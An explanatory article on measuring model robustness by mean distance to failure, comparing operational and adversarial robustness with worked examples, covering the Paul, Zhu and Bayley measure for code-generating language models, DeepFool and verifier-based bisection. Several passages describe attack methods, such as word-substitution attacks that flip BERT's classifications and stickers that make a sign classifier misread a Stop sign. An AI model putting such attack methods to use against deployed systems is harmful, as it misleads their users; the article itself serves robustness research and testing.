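# Measuring operational robustness by the expected distance to failure, compared with adversarial robustness

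## What is being measured, and in which setting

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing well when its inputs change. *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) cites ISO standard 24029, which defines robustness more broadly as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No test can cover every circumstance, so testers have to choose which changes to consider and what number to report.

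One candidate for that number is the mean distance to failure. The tester takes a set of ordinary inputs (seed inputs), finds the smallest change to each that makes the model fail, and averages the sizes of those changes. "Distance" here means the size of a change, such as how many pixels differ or how far a reworded request departs from the original. Paul, Zhu and Bayley of Oxford Brookes University proposed this measure in February 2026 for large language models that write code, and revised the paper in November 2026 under the title *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*.

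### Adversarial examples

Interest in small input changes goes back to a finding about image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find the smallest pixel change that would make the network choose a different class. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that somebody makes by slightly changing an ordinary one so that the model gives a wrong answer, though a person would still give the same answer as before.

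The standard example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They worked out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of a classifier named GoogLeNet, then moved every value in that direction by the same small amount, ε. They set ε to 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier's output changed from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the two pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the failure using a simple linear model with n input values and weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts this model's output by ε × m × n. Each change has a negligible effect, but the effects add up because a picture has a great many values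 and all the changes push the output the same way.

The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so they do far less damage than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits. Adversarial changes found by search, about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly legible to a person.

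These results gave researchers a reason to test models on small input changes as well as on fresh data, because accuracy on fresh data did not predict how well a model would withstand such changes. In the same digit experiments, a network with two hidden layers misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test digits, but an average change of 0.058 was enough to make it fail on its entire training set. A linear classifier misclassified 20% of the test digits but had a larger distance to failure, since an attacker needed an average change of 0.14 to make it fail on its entire training set.

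Szegedy and colleagues reported the average size of the change. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size of the change and counted errors. With changes of size ε = 0.25, one type of network that gets about 1% of ordinary digits wrong misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones. Both measures are still used.

Text needs a different kind of change, because a word can't be shifted by a small amount such as 0.007. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) describes a program that deletes each word of a text in turn to find which deletions most reduce the classifier's score, then replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms until the output flips. In the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," the program replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully",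 which reversed the classification of the review as positive or negative. On a set of such reviews, the language model BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when the program changed about a sixth of the words. When the program picked the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

Researchers dispute how many of these altered texts are really adversarial examples. Jin and colleagues asked judges to compare whole sentences, and the judges mostly found the meaning unchanged. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, showed judges the swapped words with only a few words of context and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. Only 24% of the swaps made by Jin and colleagues' program scored above "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues estimated from such ratings that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks by four such programs change the meaning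 of the text. Their estimate treats the swaps in a text as independent, so the percentages are rough, but the low ratings of single swaps matter even without it. If a variant (a changed version of a seed input) means something else, a different output may be correct, and the tester has then recorded a failure where there was none.

### Who or what changes the input

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep performing when someone searches for a change that will make it fail. Operational robustness is its ability to keep performing when inputs vary as they do in ordinary use, without anyone trying to make it fail. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls the second kind non-adversarial robustness, and lists sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and drift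 over time as non-adversarial.

Whether an altered input counts as ordinary use or an attack depends on what caused the change, and the input's appearance can be a poor guide to that. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed where to put a few black and white stickers on a real Stop sign so that a classifier would output "Speed Limit 45". It did so in 100% of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. They shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, which drivers often see on signs and ignore. The stickered sign is an attack because somebody calculated where to place the marks, while a sign with real graffiti belongs to ordinary use, even if the two look much the same to a passer-by.

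The size of the change is not a reliable guide either. The change to the panda was nearly invisible, while heavy rain alters most of a picture. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier of 14 kinds of traffic sign on images with five levels of rain and snow. In the heaviest rain, an ordinarily trained model was right 57.9% of the time, and a model trained to withstand small adversarial pixel changes was right 54.0% of the time, so robustness in one setting need not carry over to the other.

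Most of the 28 open-source robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues catalogued deal with adversarial attacks that alter a model's input at the time of use.

### One input at a time, or one condition at a time

Paul and colleagues describe a micro and a macro approach to testing robustness, either of which can be used whatever causes the input to change. The micro approach measures how far a single input can move before the model fails. Their example is the expected smallest number of pixels that must change in a street scene before a car's object detector makes an error. The macro approach groups inputs by condition and compares performance across conditions, for instance by checking whether detection accuracy stays above 90% in all weather.

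*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) reports a macro result of this kind. It compares how accurately 23 open models answer the same questions about clean video clips and about copies with artificial bad weather. On driving scenes, average accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points in snow, 8.9 in rain and 8.7 in fog. A tester cannot work out from these averages how much snow can be added to a particular clip before a model answers wrongly.

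Macro results also depend on how the tester obtains the inputs for each condition. The traffic-sign system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which combines a camera with laser ranging, missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather and 0.72% in fog, but only 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. Rain and snow are unlikely to make signs easier to see, so other things probably changed along with the weather. The paper attributes its night-time results partly to lower speeds, which give the system more frames of each sign, and the same may be true of snow. Adding artificial weather to a clean clip isolates the effect of the weather, whereas results from data sorted by condition also reflect other differences, such as speed.

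Research on attacks has mostly taken the micro approach, while research on ordinary variation has mostly taken the macro approach. Paul and colleagues set out to fill the gap with a micro measure of operational robustness. They wanted to know, for example, whether replacing one word of a programming request with a synonym can produce a completely different program. Such a measure is awkward because the tester has to search for the nearest failure, much as an attacker would, even though no user is searching. It still counts as operational because the tester searches only among variants that ordinary use could produce.

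### Mean distance to failure, robust accuracy and failure probability

Mean distance to failure is an alternative to two better-established measures, robust accuracy and failure probability. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under every change up to a fixed size. This size, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change an attacker may make, and it is usually written ε, the symbol Goodfellow and colleagues used. Failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes the model fail. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile when it describes the inputs a system will receive in use.

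For a classifier of road signs, the questions come out as follows.

| Measure | Question about the road-sign classifier | What the tester has to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to failure | On average, how much must a picture of a sign change before the classifier gets it wrong? | Which changes to consider, and how to measure their size |
| Robust accuracy | What share of sign pictures does it get right whatever an attacker does within the budget? | Which changes to consider, how to measure them, and the perturbation budget |
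| Failure probability | How likely is it to get the next sign on the road wrong? | The operational profile |

Suppose a classifier correctly labels five pictures of signs, and the nearest failures are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 14 units away. The mean distance to failure is 6. If an attacker can make the same kinds of change with a budget of 4 units, only two of the five pictures are still certain to be classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 40%. Both figures come from the same five distances, but the mean uses no cut-off, while robust accuracy depends only on how many distances exceed the budget.

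Failure probability can't be calculated from the five distances, because they don't measure how often a change of 1 unit or of 10 units occurs on the road. Failure probability is closer to the macro approach. Suppose the classifier fails on 1% of signs in dry weather and 11% in rain. A change in the operational profile alone then raises its failure probability from 2%, where 10% of the signs it classifies are wet, to 5%, where 40% are wet.

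Engineers who need a failure probability therefore have to specify what the profile contains. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) draws on practice in airborne software to argue for including abnormal and limiting inputs along with normal ones. For inputs that are corrupted in use, *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) distinguishes inputs optimised against a classifier from random corruptions, which follow a statistical distribution, and identifies the random corruptions as the ones that can be used to estimate failure probability.

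The measurement also depends on what counts as failure. Many studies call a classifier robust around an input if its output stays the same everywhere within distance ε. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) warns that this evidence cannot directly support a reliability claim unless the tester also checks outputs against the true label. A classifier that labels a Stop sign "Yield" under every change within ε meets this definition of robustness, even though the label is wrong.

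### Where the expected-distance definition comes from

Averaging the smallest harmful change is an old idea in research on attacks. According to Paul and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues averaged it over the inputs a model classified correctly, and Fawzi and colleagues later averaged it over a whole test set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who devised the DeepFool attack, defined the average theoretically as the expected size of the smallest change that alters the model's output, relative to the size of the input.

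Paul and colleagues also measure the expected size of the smallest change that causes failure, but they do not divide it by the size of the input, and they search only within a scenario domain, the set of inputs that can arise under a stated condition of use. One of their examples is driving in rain, but their experiments cover a different one, in which programmers word the same request in different ways. They did not apply the measure to road signs or any other images.

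## The definition, part by part

Paul and colleagues define their measure in two steps, one for a single seed input and one for the whole set. Write t for a seed input, D for the scenario domain and d(t, x) for the distance between t and a variant x. The distance to failure of t is

Δ(t) = the smallest d(t, x) among all x in D on which the model fails.

The mean distance to failure is the expected value of Δ(t) over the distribution of seed inputs. With n seed inputs, a tester estimates it by an ordinary average:

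R = (Δ(t₁) + Δ(t₂) + … + Δ(tₙ)) / n.

Before computing R, the tester must decide where the seed inputs come from, which variants belong to D, how d measures a change, what counts as failure, and how to combine the distances. Researchers have used closely related formulas since 2013, but they have made these five decisions differently, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

### How the formula developed

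Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change to an image, which they called distortion, by squaring the change in each pixel, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Their images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so multiplying by 28, the square root of 784, converts their figures into the Euclidean length that later papers use. Their average of 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers becomes about 1.6. Without this conversion, their networks would appear 28 times less robust than they are when compared with those in later papers.

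Average distortion can also vary between networks of the same design. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeats the measurement on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and reports a mean of 0.089 over 900 altered digits. Szegedy and colleagues obtained 0.065 for the same design. Differences in training, the choice of digits or the search could each explain part of the gap.

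In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot and colleagues (2015) defined robustness as the expected (average) size of the smallest change that gives a different output. They left open the norm (the rule for measuring size), which they said should suit the context. They wanted to judge a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first one instead of on plain labels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, later attacked such networks with a stronger search and concluded that the defence "provides only limited value". A weak search that misses the nearest failure overestimates the distance to it, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

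*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) divides the smallest change that alters the output for each picture by the picture's Euclidean length, then averages the results. A score of 0.02 therefore means that the smallest such change is, on average, one-fiftieth as long as the picture.

All these definitions search over any change to the pixels. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, had already restricted the search to shifted, rotated or resized versions of the original picture. They found the smallest such transformation that changes the classifier's output and averaged its size over a set of pictures. They wanted to find out whether classifiers ignore changes of position and angle as people do, and their measure doesn't involve an attacker.

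Paul and colleagues generalize this kind of restriction by replacing the set of inputs an attacker could produce with the scenario domain. They also broaden the failure test, but otherwise leave the formula for the distance to failure unchanged. If the attacker can also produce every variant in the scenario domain, the operational distance can't be smaller than the adversarial one, because the minimum over part of a set is never below the minimum over the whole. For instance, an attacker who may alter any pixel by any amount can reproduce fog and can also make changes that fog can't. This guarantee no longer holds when the attacker has a small perturbation budget, since thick fog changes a picture by far more than the budget allows.

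### A worst case around each seed input

Even when the search covers only ordinary variants, Δ(t) may not be typical of ordinary use, because it is a minimum and depends only on the nearest variant that fails. Suppose a programming request has 200 variants, and the model fails on one of them at a distance of 0.2 and passes the other 199. For a second request, the model fails on every variant at a distance of 0.2 or more. Both requests have a distance to failure of 0.2, although a user who rewords the second is far more likely to encounter a failure. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that a model need not always fail beyond this distance. The expected distance averages Δ(t) only across seed inputs, and large values can mask a few very small ones.

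A tester could instead record how many variants fail. Paul and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind by Hendrycks and Dietterich, who corrupt pictures in many ways, each at five levels of severity, and measure the share that a classifier gets wrong. For each kind of corruption, they add up the error rates at the five levels and divide the total by the total for AlexNet, an older network. They then average these ratios over all kinds of corruption. The resulting score reflects how often the classifier fails on corrupted pictures but does not measure the distance to failure.

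Taking the mean across seed inputs is also optional. A tester might prefer the minimum, which describes the most fragile seed input. The mean and minimum differ widely in an example from *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025), where a classifier takes a single number and outputs 1 if it is at least about 0.6946 and 0 otherwise. The training data are 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, which lie 0.695, 0.395, 0.295, 0.005 and 0.305 from the switching point. The mean distance is 0.339, and the minimum is 0.005. If the tester takes the minimum over all possible numbers instead of these five, it is zero, because a number can lie exactly at the switching point. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that the same holds for every classifier with continuous inputs that doesn't always give the same output. A tester can therefore use the minimum to compare models only by fixing a finite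 set of seed inputs.

| Decision | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs to search | The attacker's set, such as all pixel changes (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | The scenario domain, such as rewordings of a request (Paul and colleagues) |
| What to record around each seed input | Distance to the nearest failure | Share of variants that fail (Hendrycks and Dietterich) |
| How to combine seed inputs | Mean | Minimum |

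A tester can make each of these three decisions separately, which gives eight possible measures. Paul and colleagues use the scenario domain, the nearest failure and the mean. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also use the nearest failure and the mean, so of the three decisions, the two measures differ only in which inputs the tester searches.

### Seed inputs and the scenario domain

The expected distance to failure depends on the distribution of tasks used to compute it. Paul and colleagues drew 900 Java programming tasks at random from their own benchmark, ScenEval, 600 from textbooks and 300 from real programming. They found that distances to failure shrink as tasks become more complex, so a different mixture would have given different scores. Suppose a model's mean distance is 0.6 on simple tasks and 0.4 on complex ones. The same model would score 0.53 with two simple tasks for every complex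 one, and 0.47 with two complex tasks for every simple one.

Earlier researchers took their seed inputs from different sources. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion on training images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used test images. Fawzi and Frossard noted that the true distribution is generally unknown, so they averaged over a random subset of the training set, large enough to give a narrow confidence interval. The narrow interval is evidence that the subset represents the training set well, but not that the training set resembles the inputs users will supply.

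Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three assumptions about inputs: any input is possible, only inputs meeting stated constraints are possible, or inputs follow a distribution. Paul and colleagues use a distribution for the seed inputs and a constraint, the scenario domain, for the variants. The domain specifies which rewordings are possible, but not how common they are. A wording that one programmer in a million would type counts as much as a popular one, and if it is the nearest failure, it determines the score for its seed input.

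In the programming experiments, the condition of use is that programmers choose different words of similar meaning. Paul and colleagues kept the sentence structure, natural language and prompting style fixed and left out spelling mistakes. They made variants by replacing up to five words in a request, each with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a model that represents words as points in space and places words used in similar ways close together. This produced an average of 236 variants per request. They accepted variants with wrong grammar or an ill-fitting word, because people also make such mistakes and a coding tool should cope with them.

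That argument covers clumsy wording but not a change of meaning. One of their seed inputs is "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character". The nearest neighbour of "with" in their list is "and", and swapping it in produces a request to replace both characters, presumably with something else. A model that then writes a different program has followed the new request, but a tester who only checks whether the output changed will record a failure at a distance of one word. Hauser and colleagues made this objection to word-swapping attacks, and it applies equally when there is no attacker. Each variant must have the same correct answer as its seed input, or the tester must work out a new one for it.

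The general definition of a scenario domain does not require a variant to have the same correct answer as its seed input. If the domain is all pictures of traffic in rain, a rainy picture of a Yield sign counts as a variant of a picture of a Stop sign. The classifier should give different outputs for the two pictures, but the difference would count as a failure. The paper's experiments largely avoid this problem because they make each variant by changing its seed input. In practice, each seed input has its own small domain, containing the changed versions that ordinary use could produce and that keep the same correct answer.

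Testers can't fully automate the check for unchanged meaning, but the work is limited because one variant determines each distance to failure. With 900 seed inputs, a person would look at 900 failing variants, reject those whose meaning has changed, and resume the search after each rejection. Paul and colleagues say that people have to judge the validity of variants informally because most applications have no precisely defined domain. They add that changing how variants are made changes the scenario and therefore the score.

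### Measuring the size of a change

For pictures, most researchers measure a change with one of four norms. They count the changed pixels (L0), add up the sizes of the changes (L1), take the Euclidean length (L2) or take the largest change to any pixel (L∞). Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. The table compares a faint change to a whole digit picture with a strong change to four pixels.

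| Norm | 784 pixels, each changed by 0.01 | 4 pixels, each changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 4 |
| L1 | 7.84 | 2 |
| L2 | 0.28 | 1 |
| L∞ | 0.01 | 0.5 |

If the faint change is the nearest failure for one classifier and the four-pixel change is the nearest failure for another, the first classifier is more robust by L0 and L1, and the second by L2 and L∞.

Dividing by the length of the picture can reverse a ranking too. Suppose two pictures have lengths 10 and 40, and classifier A fails at distances 1 and 3, while classifier B fails at 1.5 and 2. Averaging the raw distances puts A ahead, by 2 to 1.75. Dividing each distance by its picture's length first, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do, puts B ahead, by 0.1 to 0.0875. Division gives more weight to failures on pictures of small length, which are mostly dark.

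Pixel norms also measure physical changes poorly. Fawzi and Frossard give the example of an object that moves a short distance in one picture, and moves much farther and rotates in another. If the object no longer overlaps its original position in either picture, both pictures are the same pixel distance from the original, even though the second change is much larger. Measuring robustness by pixel distance would therefore give a classifier no extra credit for handling the larger change.

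With a single kind of change, the tester can use the physical quantity directly and report, say, that a classifier fails after a rotation of 20 degrees on average. Engineers can interpret that figure, and converting degrees into radians multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. When two kinds of change occur together, the ranking can depend on how many degrees a one-pixel shift counts as. Suppose model A first fails at a rotation of 10 degrees or a shift of 6 pixels, and model B at 20 degrees or 3 pixels. If a pixel counts as one degree, the nearest failures are at 6 for A and 3 for B, so A is more robust. If a pixel counts as five degrees, they are at 10 for A and 15 for B, so B is more robust.

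Fawzi and Frossard avoid choosing an exchange rate by measuring how much the pixels change as the original picture gradually turns and moves into the altered version. They add up the changes at each step and take the route with the smallest total. Rotating a plain disc about its centre gives a distance of zero, while rotating a long thin shape gives a large one. They then divide the total by the length of the picture as a vector of pixel values. The result measures shifts, rotations and changes of size in the same unit, but that unit is hard to explain to someone who needs to know what camera angle is acceptable.

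Weather and image corruption usually come in numbered levels, such as the five levels of rain and snow in the traffic-sign tests by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues. Averaging the level numbers treats the steps between them as equal, which can change which model ranks higher. Suppose level 1 is a fog density of 1 and each further level doubles the density. On the same two pictures, model A fails at densities of 1 and 16, and model B at 4 and 8. By density, A has the larger mean distance, 8.5 against 6. By level, A fails at 1 and 5 and B at 3 and 4, so B has the larger mean, 3.5 against 3.

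Text has no natural unit. Paul and colleagues ordered the variants by ten different measures. Some count shared words or word sequences (BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR) or shared runs of letters (ChrF), and others count the edits needed to turn one text into the other. Two compare the texts as points in a numerical space, by distance or by angle. Another uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. Several of these are similarity scores, and for those, a robust model fails only when the similarity is low.

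They tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon. Gemini Pro came first on nine of the ten measures and second to Codex on BLEU. Falcon was slightly ahead of Llama 2 by the distance between points and slightly behind it by RoBERTa. Both reversals fall within the margins of error. The choice of measure affected whether a difference was detectable more than it affected the ranking. Using RoBERTa, paired statistical tests found a difference between Gemini Pro and each of the other three models. They found no difference between Gemini Pro and Codex using any other measure, and no differences between any models using the word-level edit count or one version of ROUGE.

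Paul and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa is the most powerful of the ten. The tests show that it detects more differences between models, but they provide no evidence that its scores match what programmers would call a small or a large rewording, because that would require asking programmers.

### What counts as failure

A tester can count an output as a failure either because it is wrong or because it differs from the model's output on the seed input. Papernot and colleagues describe the smallest change needed to "misclassify" an input, which suggests the first meaning, but their formula only requires a different output. If a classifier already mislabels a picture, a change that corrects the label satisfies the formula.

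Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, point out that a definition based on difference does not involve the true label. Researchers can therefore estimate the distance on unlabelled data. This is an advantage in operation, where there may be thousands of logged requests and no labels.

Paul and colleagues also define failure as a difference. A classifier fails on a variant if the label changes, and a model that writes text or code fails if the two outputs are further apart than a fixed threshold. To compare programs, they generate test inputs from both the program written for the seed request and the one written for the variant. They run both programs on all of these inputs and record a failure if any result differs, so programs that look different but behave alike pass. In the February version, they explain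 that they do not require an absolute test of correctness because it is hard to establish whether generated code is correct, even with a reference solution. But both versions of the paper also describe checking generated code against a reference solution, which is a test of correctness, so it is unclear which test produced the published scores.

The two tests can give quite different results when the model already fails on a seed input. Suppose a model handles three of five seed inputs correctly, with distances to failure of 4, 5 and 6, and gets the other two wrong. If failure means a wrong output, the distance for those two is zero and the mean is 3. If the tester leaves them out, the mean is 5. According to Paul and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues left such inputs out. If failure means a changed output, and the two wrong outputs persist up to distances of 7 and 8, the mean is 6, the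 highest of the three, because persistent wrong outputs raise the score.

Leaving out failed seed inputs can distort comparisons between models, because each model is then scored on its own set. A weak model may answer only the easiest inputs correctly, and if these also tolerate larger changes, its average will rise. Comparing the models only on seed inputs that all of them handle correctly removes this effect, but the score then covers a narrower set of inputs.

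A model that gives the same output for every input never fails under the difference test, so its distance to failure is unlimited. Papernot and colleagues noticed this and wrote that they do not consider all inputs, since a constant function would otherwise be the ideal robust classifier. Limiting the seed inputs to natural ones does not solve the problem, because a constant function is also constant on natural inputs. Mandal and Guo (2023), in *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, repeat both the formula and the caution about constant functions. They report accuracy separately, which exposes such a model.

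Experiments with real classifiers also suggest, though less clearly, that a more accurate network is not necessarily more robust. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network with a 22.6% error rate had a robustness score of 0.030, while one with an 11.5% error rate scored 0.023. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, CaffeNet had a higher error rate than GoogLeNet (42.6% against 31.3%) but also a higher robustness score (0.0027 against 0.0019). On handwritten digits, the more accurate of two networks was also the more robust. A tester interested in both accuracy and robustness therefore has to measure each.

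Many language models choose their words partly at random and may write two different programs for the same request. Under the difference test, such a model can fail on an unchanged seed input, at a distance of zero. Paul and colleagues' definition assumes that each input has one output. To apply it to such a model, the tester has to switch off the randomness where possible, or repeat each request and decide how many differing results count as a failure.

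Sometimes the tester finds no failure. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, and one infinite distance makes the mean infinite. Paul and colleagues keep adding variants until the model fails, which works only if there is a failure to find. Fawzi and Frossard stopped their search after 50,000 steps, although in their experiments it always found a failure sooner. In some domains the distance has a natural maximum. For example, a picture can't turn by more than 180 degrees, and a request has a limited number of words to replace.

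When the search reaches such a limit, the tester knows only that the distance is at least that large. Recording the limit as the distance lowers the mean, especially for the most robust models, because they reach the limit most often. Leaving these seed inputs out is worse, since it discards the model's best results. The median is safer as long as fewer than half of the seed inputs reach the limit. For example, the median of 2, 3, 4, 5 and "more than 20" is 4, whatever the last distance is. Etmann and colleagues reported medians for a related reason, because some of their searches returned a few extremely large distances.

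### Maximal safe distance

Paul and colleagues report the maximal safe distance as well as the distance to failure. They call a variant safe if the model passes it and every variant nearer to the seed input. The maximal safe distance is the distance of the farthest safe variant. The following example uses the request to replace a character and five variants that the word-replacement method can produce. The distances and results are invented.

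| Words replaced | Distance from seed input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "another" by "one" | 0.10 | Pass |
| "Write" by "Writing" | 0.15 | Pass |
| "specified" by "applicable" | 0.30 | Pass |
| "specified" by "parameter" | 0.50 | Fail |
| "specified" by "parameter" and "another" by "a" | 0.60 | Pass |

The distance to failure is 0.50 and the maximal safe distance is 0.30. The variant at 0.60 passes but isn't safe, because the model fails on a nearer one. There are no variants between 0.30 and 0.50 for the model to pass or fail. If the variant at 0.10 had failed, the maximal safe distance would have been zero, the distance of the seed input from itself.

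Paul and colleagues prove that the maximal safe distance never exceeds the distance to failure and that no variant lies strictly between them. The two are equal if the model passes a variant at the same distance as the nearest variant it fails. Such ties are common when the tester measures distance by counting replaced words, since every one-word replacement then has a distance of 1. Their program puts tied variants in random order and stops at the first failure, so it can report a maximal safe distance below the true one.

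With continuous inputs there are no gaps between variants, and the two quantities coincide. There may then be no nearest failure. The one-number classifier described by Izza and Marques-Silva outputs 1 at the switching point and 0 at every number below it. For the input 0.7, every failing number has another failing number slightly closer to 0.7. Etmann and colleagues therefore define the distance as an infimum, the largest distance such that no failure is closer. Here it is about 0.005, the distance to the switching point.

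The gap was small for the programming requests. Gemini Pro's mean distance to failure was 0.531 and its mean maximal safe distance was 0.499, measured by the distance between points. Across all four models and ten measures, the gap averaged about 5% of the size of the scores, though it was about 11% for the letter-level edit count. Paul and colleagues prove that adding variants generally narrows the gap, and they take the 5% as the error rate of their data.

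That reading is too favourable, because the gap shows only how closely spaced the tested variants are near the first failure, and not how the model handles variants that the tester never generated. In the example above, suppose that replacing "program" with "method" would make the model fail at a distance of 0.05, but GloVe does not supply "method" as a neighbour. The tester would still report 0.30 and 0.50, although the true distance to failure is 0.05. Paul and colleagues say that to rule this out, the set of variants must contain everything in the scenario domain up to the first failure found. They add that this is difficult, if not impossible, to establish in practice.

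## Finding the nearest failure when inputs vary continuously

Paul and colleagues had an average of 236 variants per programming request, so they could try them in order of distance until the model failed. A tester who changes pixel values, brightness or camera angle can't do this, because there is always another variant between any two. The tester usually can't find the exact distance to failure, and looks for upper and lower bounds on it instead. Any input on which the model fails gives an upper bound, since the nearest failure can't be farther away. A proof that no failure lies within some radius gives a lower bound.

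Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that deciding whether a neural network keeps the right label under every change up to a given size is NP-hard, and that the running time of exact methods grows exponentially in the worst case. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that most researchers therefore settle for a lower bound.

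Most of these methods come from research on attacks, which can change the pixels in any way. Their lower bounds also hold within the scenario domain, since ordinary use produces only some of these changes. The upper bounds may not hold there, because the failure an attack finds may be on a picture that ordinary use would never produce. Finding an upper bound on the operational distance therefore requires searching within the scenario domain.

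### DeepFool step by step

DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues devised, searches for a small change in Euclidean length. Take a classifier that computes a score f(x) and outputs class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the boundary between the classes. If f were linear, the shortest way to the boundary would follow the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which the score changes fastest, and its length would be |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, the score divided by its steepness. A network's score is not linear, so DeepFool repeats this calculation:

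1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current input.
2. Treat the score as linear and move to the point where it would reach zero, x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².
3. Stop if the output has changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1 from the new point.

Suppose the input is a single positive number x, the score is x² − 4 and the seed input is 3. The boundary is at 2, so the true distance is 1. The score at 3 is 5 and the slope is 6, so DeepFool moves by 5/6 to about 2.167. The score there is 0.694 and the slope is 4.333, so the next step moves to 2.006. A third step comes within 0.00002 of the boundary. Steps that aim exactly at the boundary may never cross it, so DeepFool finally multiplies the total change by 1.02. The resulting distance is about 1.02, slightly more than the true distance.

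With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates at each step the distance to the boundary between the current class and each other class, then moves towards the nearest boundary.

DeepFool's distance estimate can be much too large when the boundary curves. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers (x, y), the score is x² + y − 4 and the seed input is (1, 0). The first step leads to (2.2, 0.6), which is across the boundary, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of 1.37. The nearest point on the boundary is at about (1.94, 0.24), which is 0.97 from the seed.

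### Bisection with a verifier

To find out how far attacks overshoot, researchers need the true minimum distance, which they can compute for very small networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the verifier Reluplex. Given a seed input and a radius, Reluplex either proves that no input within the radius gets a particular wrong label or returns one that does.

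Carlini and colleagues narrowed down the distance to the nearest failure by bisection. If an attack has found a failure at a distance of 0.042, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 0.042, so the tester runs the verifier at a radius of 0.021. The lower bound rises to 0.021 if the verifier proves there is no failure within that radius, and the upper bound falls to 0.021 or less if it finds one. Each run at least halves the interval. They stopped once the interval was narrower than 0.001, which takes at most six runs in this example.

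Bisection is valid here because the verifier's proof covers every input inside the radius. Running the model on one input at the midpoint would not be enough, because a model can pass on one variant and still fail on a nearer one.

Carlini and colleagues took ten handwritten digits and searched for the nearest picture that would get each of the nine wrong labels, 90 searches in all. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units. With size measured by the largest change to any pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of the searches. In those 38, the attack by Carlini and Wagner had found failures at an average distance of 0.042, against a true minimum of 0.038, and the average gap per search was about 12%. (These are distances to one chosen wrong label. The distance to failure of a digit is the smallest of its nine.)

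In many cases the error was much larger than the average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's best result. This happens because the attack follows the slope from its starting point and can settle in a local minimum. Starting from random points nearby did not help much, so agreement between several runs is weak evidence that the attack has found the nearest failure.

An attack that overestimates the minimum distance can still be used to compare models if it overestimates by a similar proportion on each. Carlini and colleagues also tested a copy of the network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). On 35 searches that Reluplex finished for both networks, the true minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Other defences may change this proportion, as defensive distillation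 did when researchers tested it with weaker attacks.

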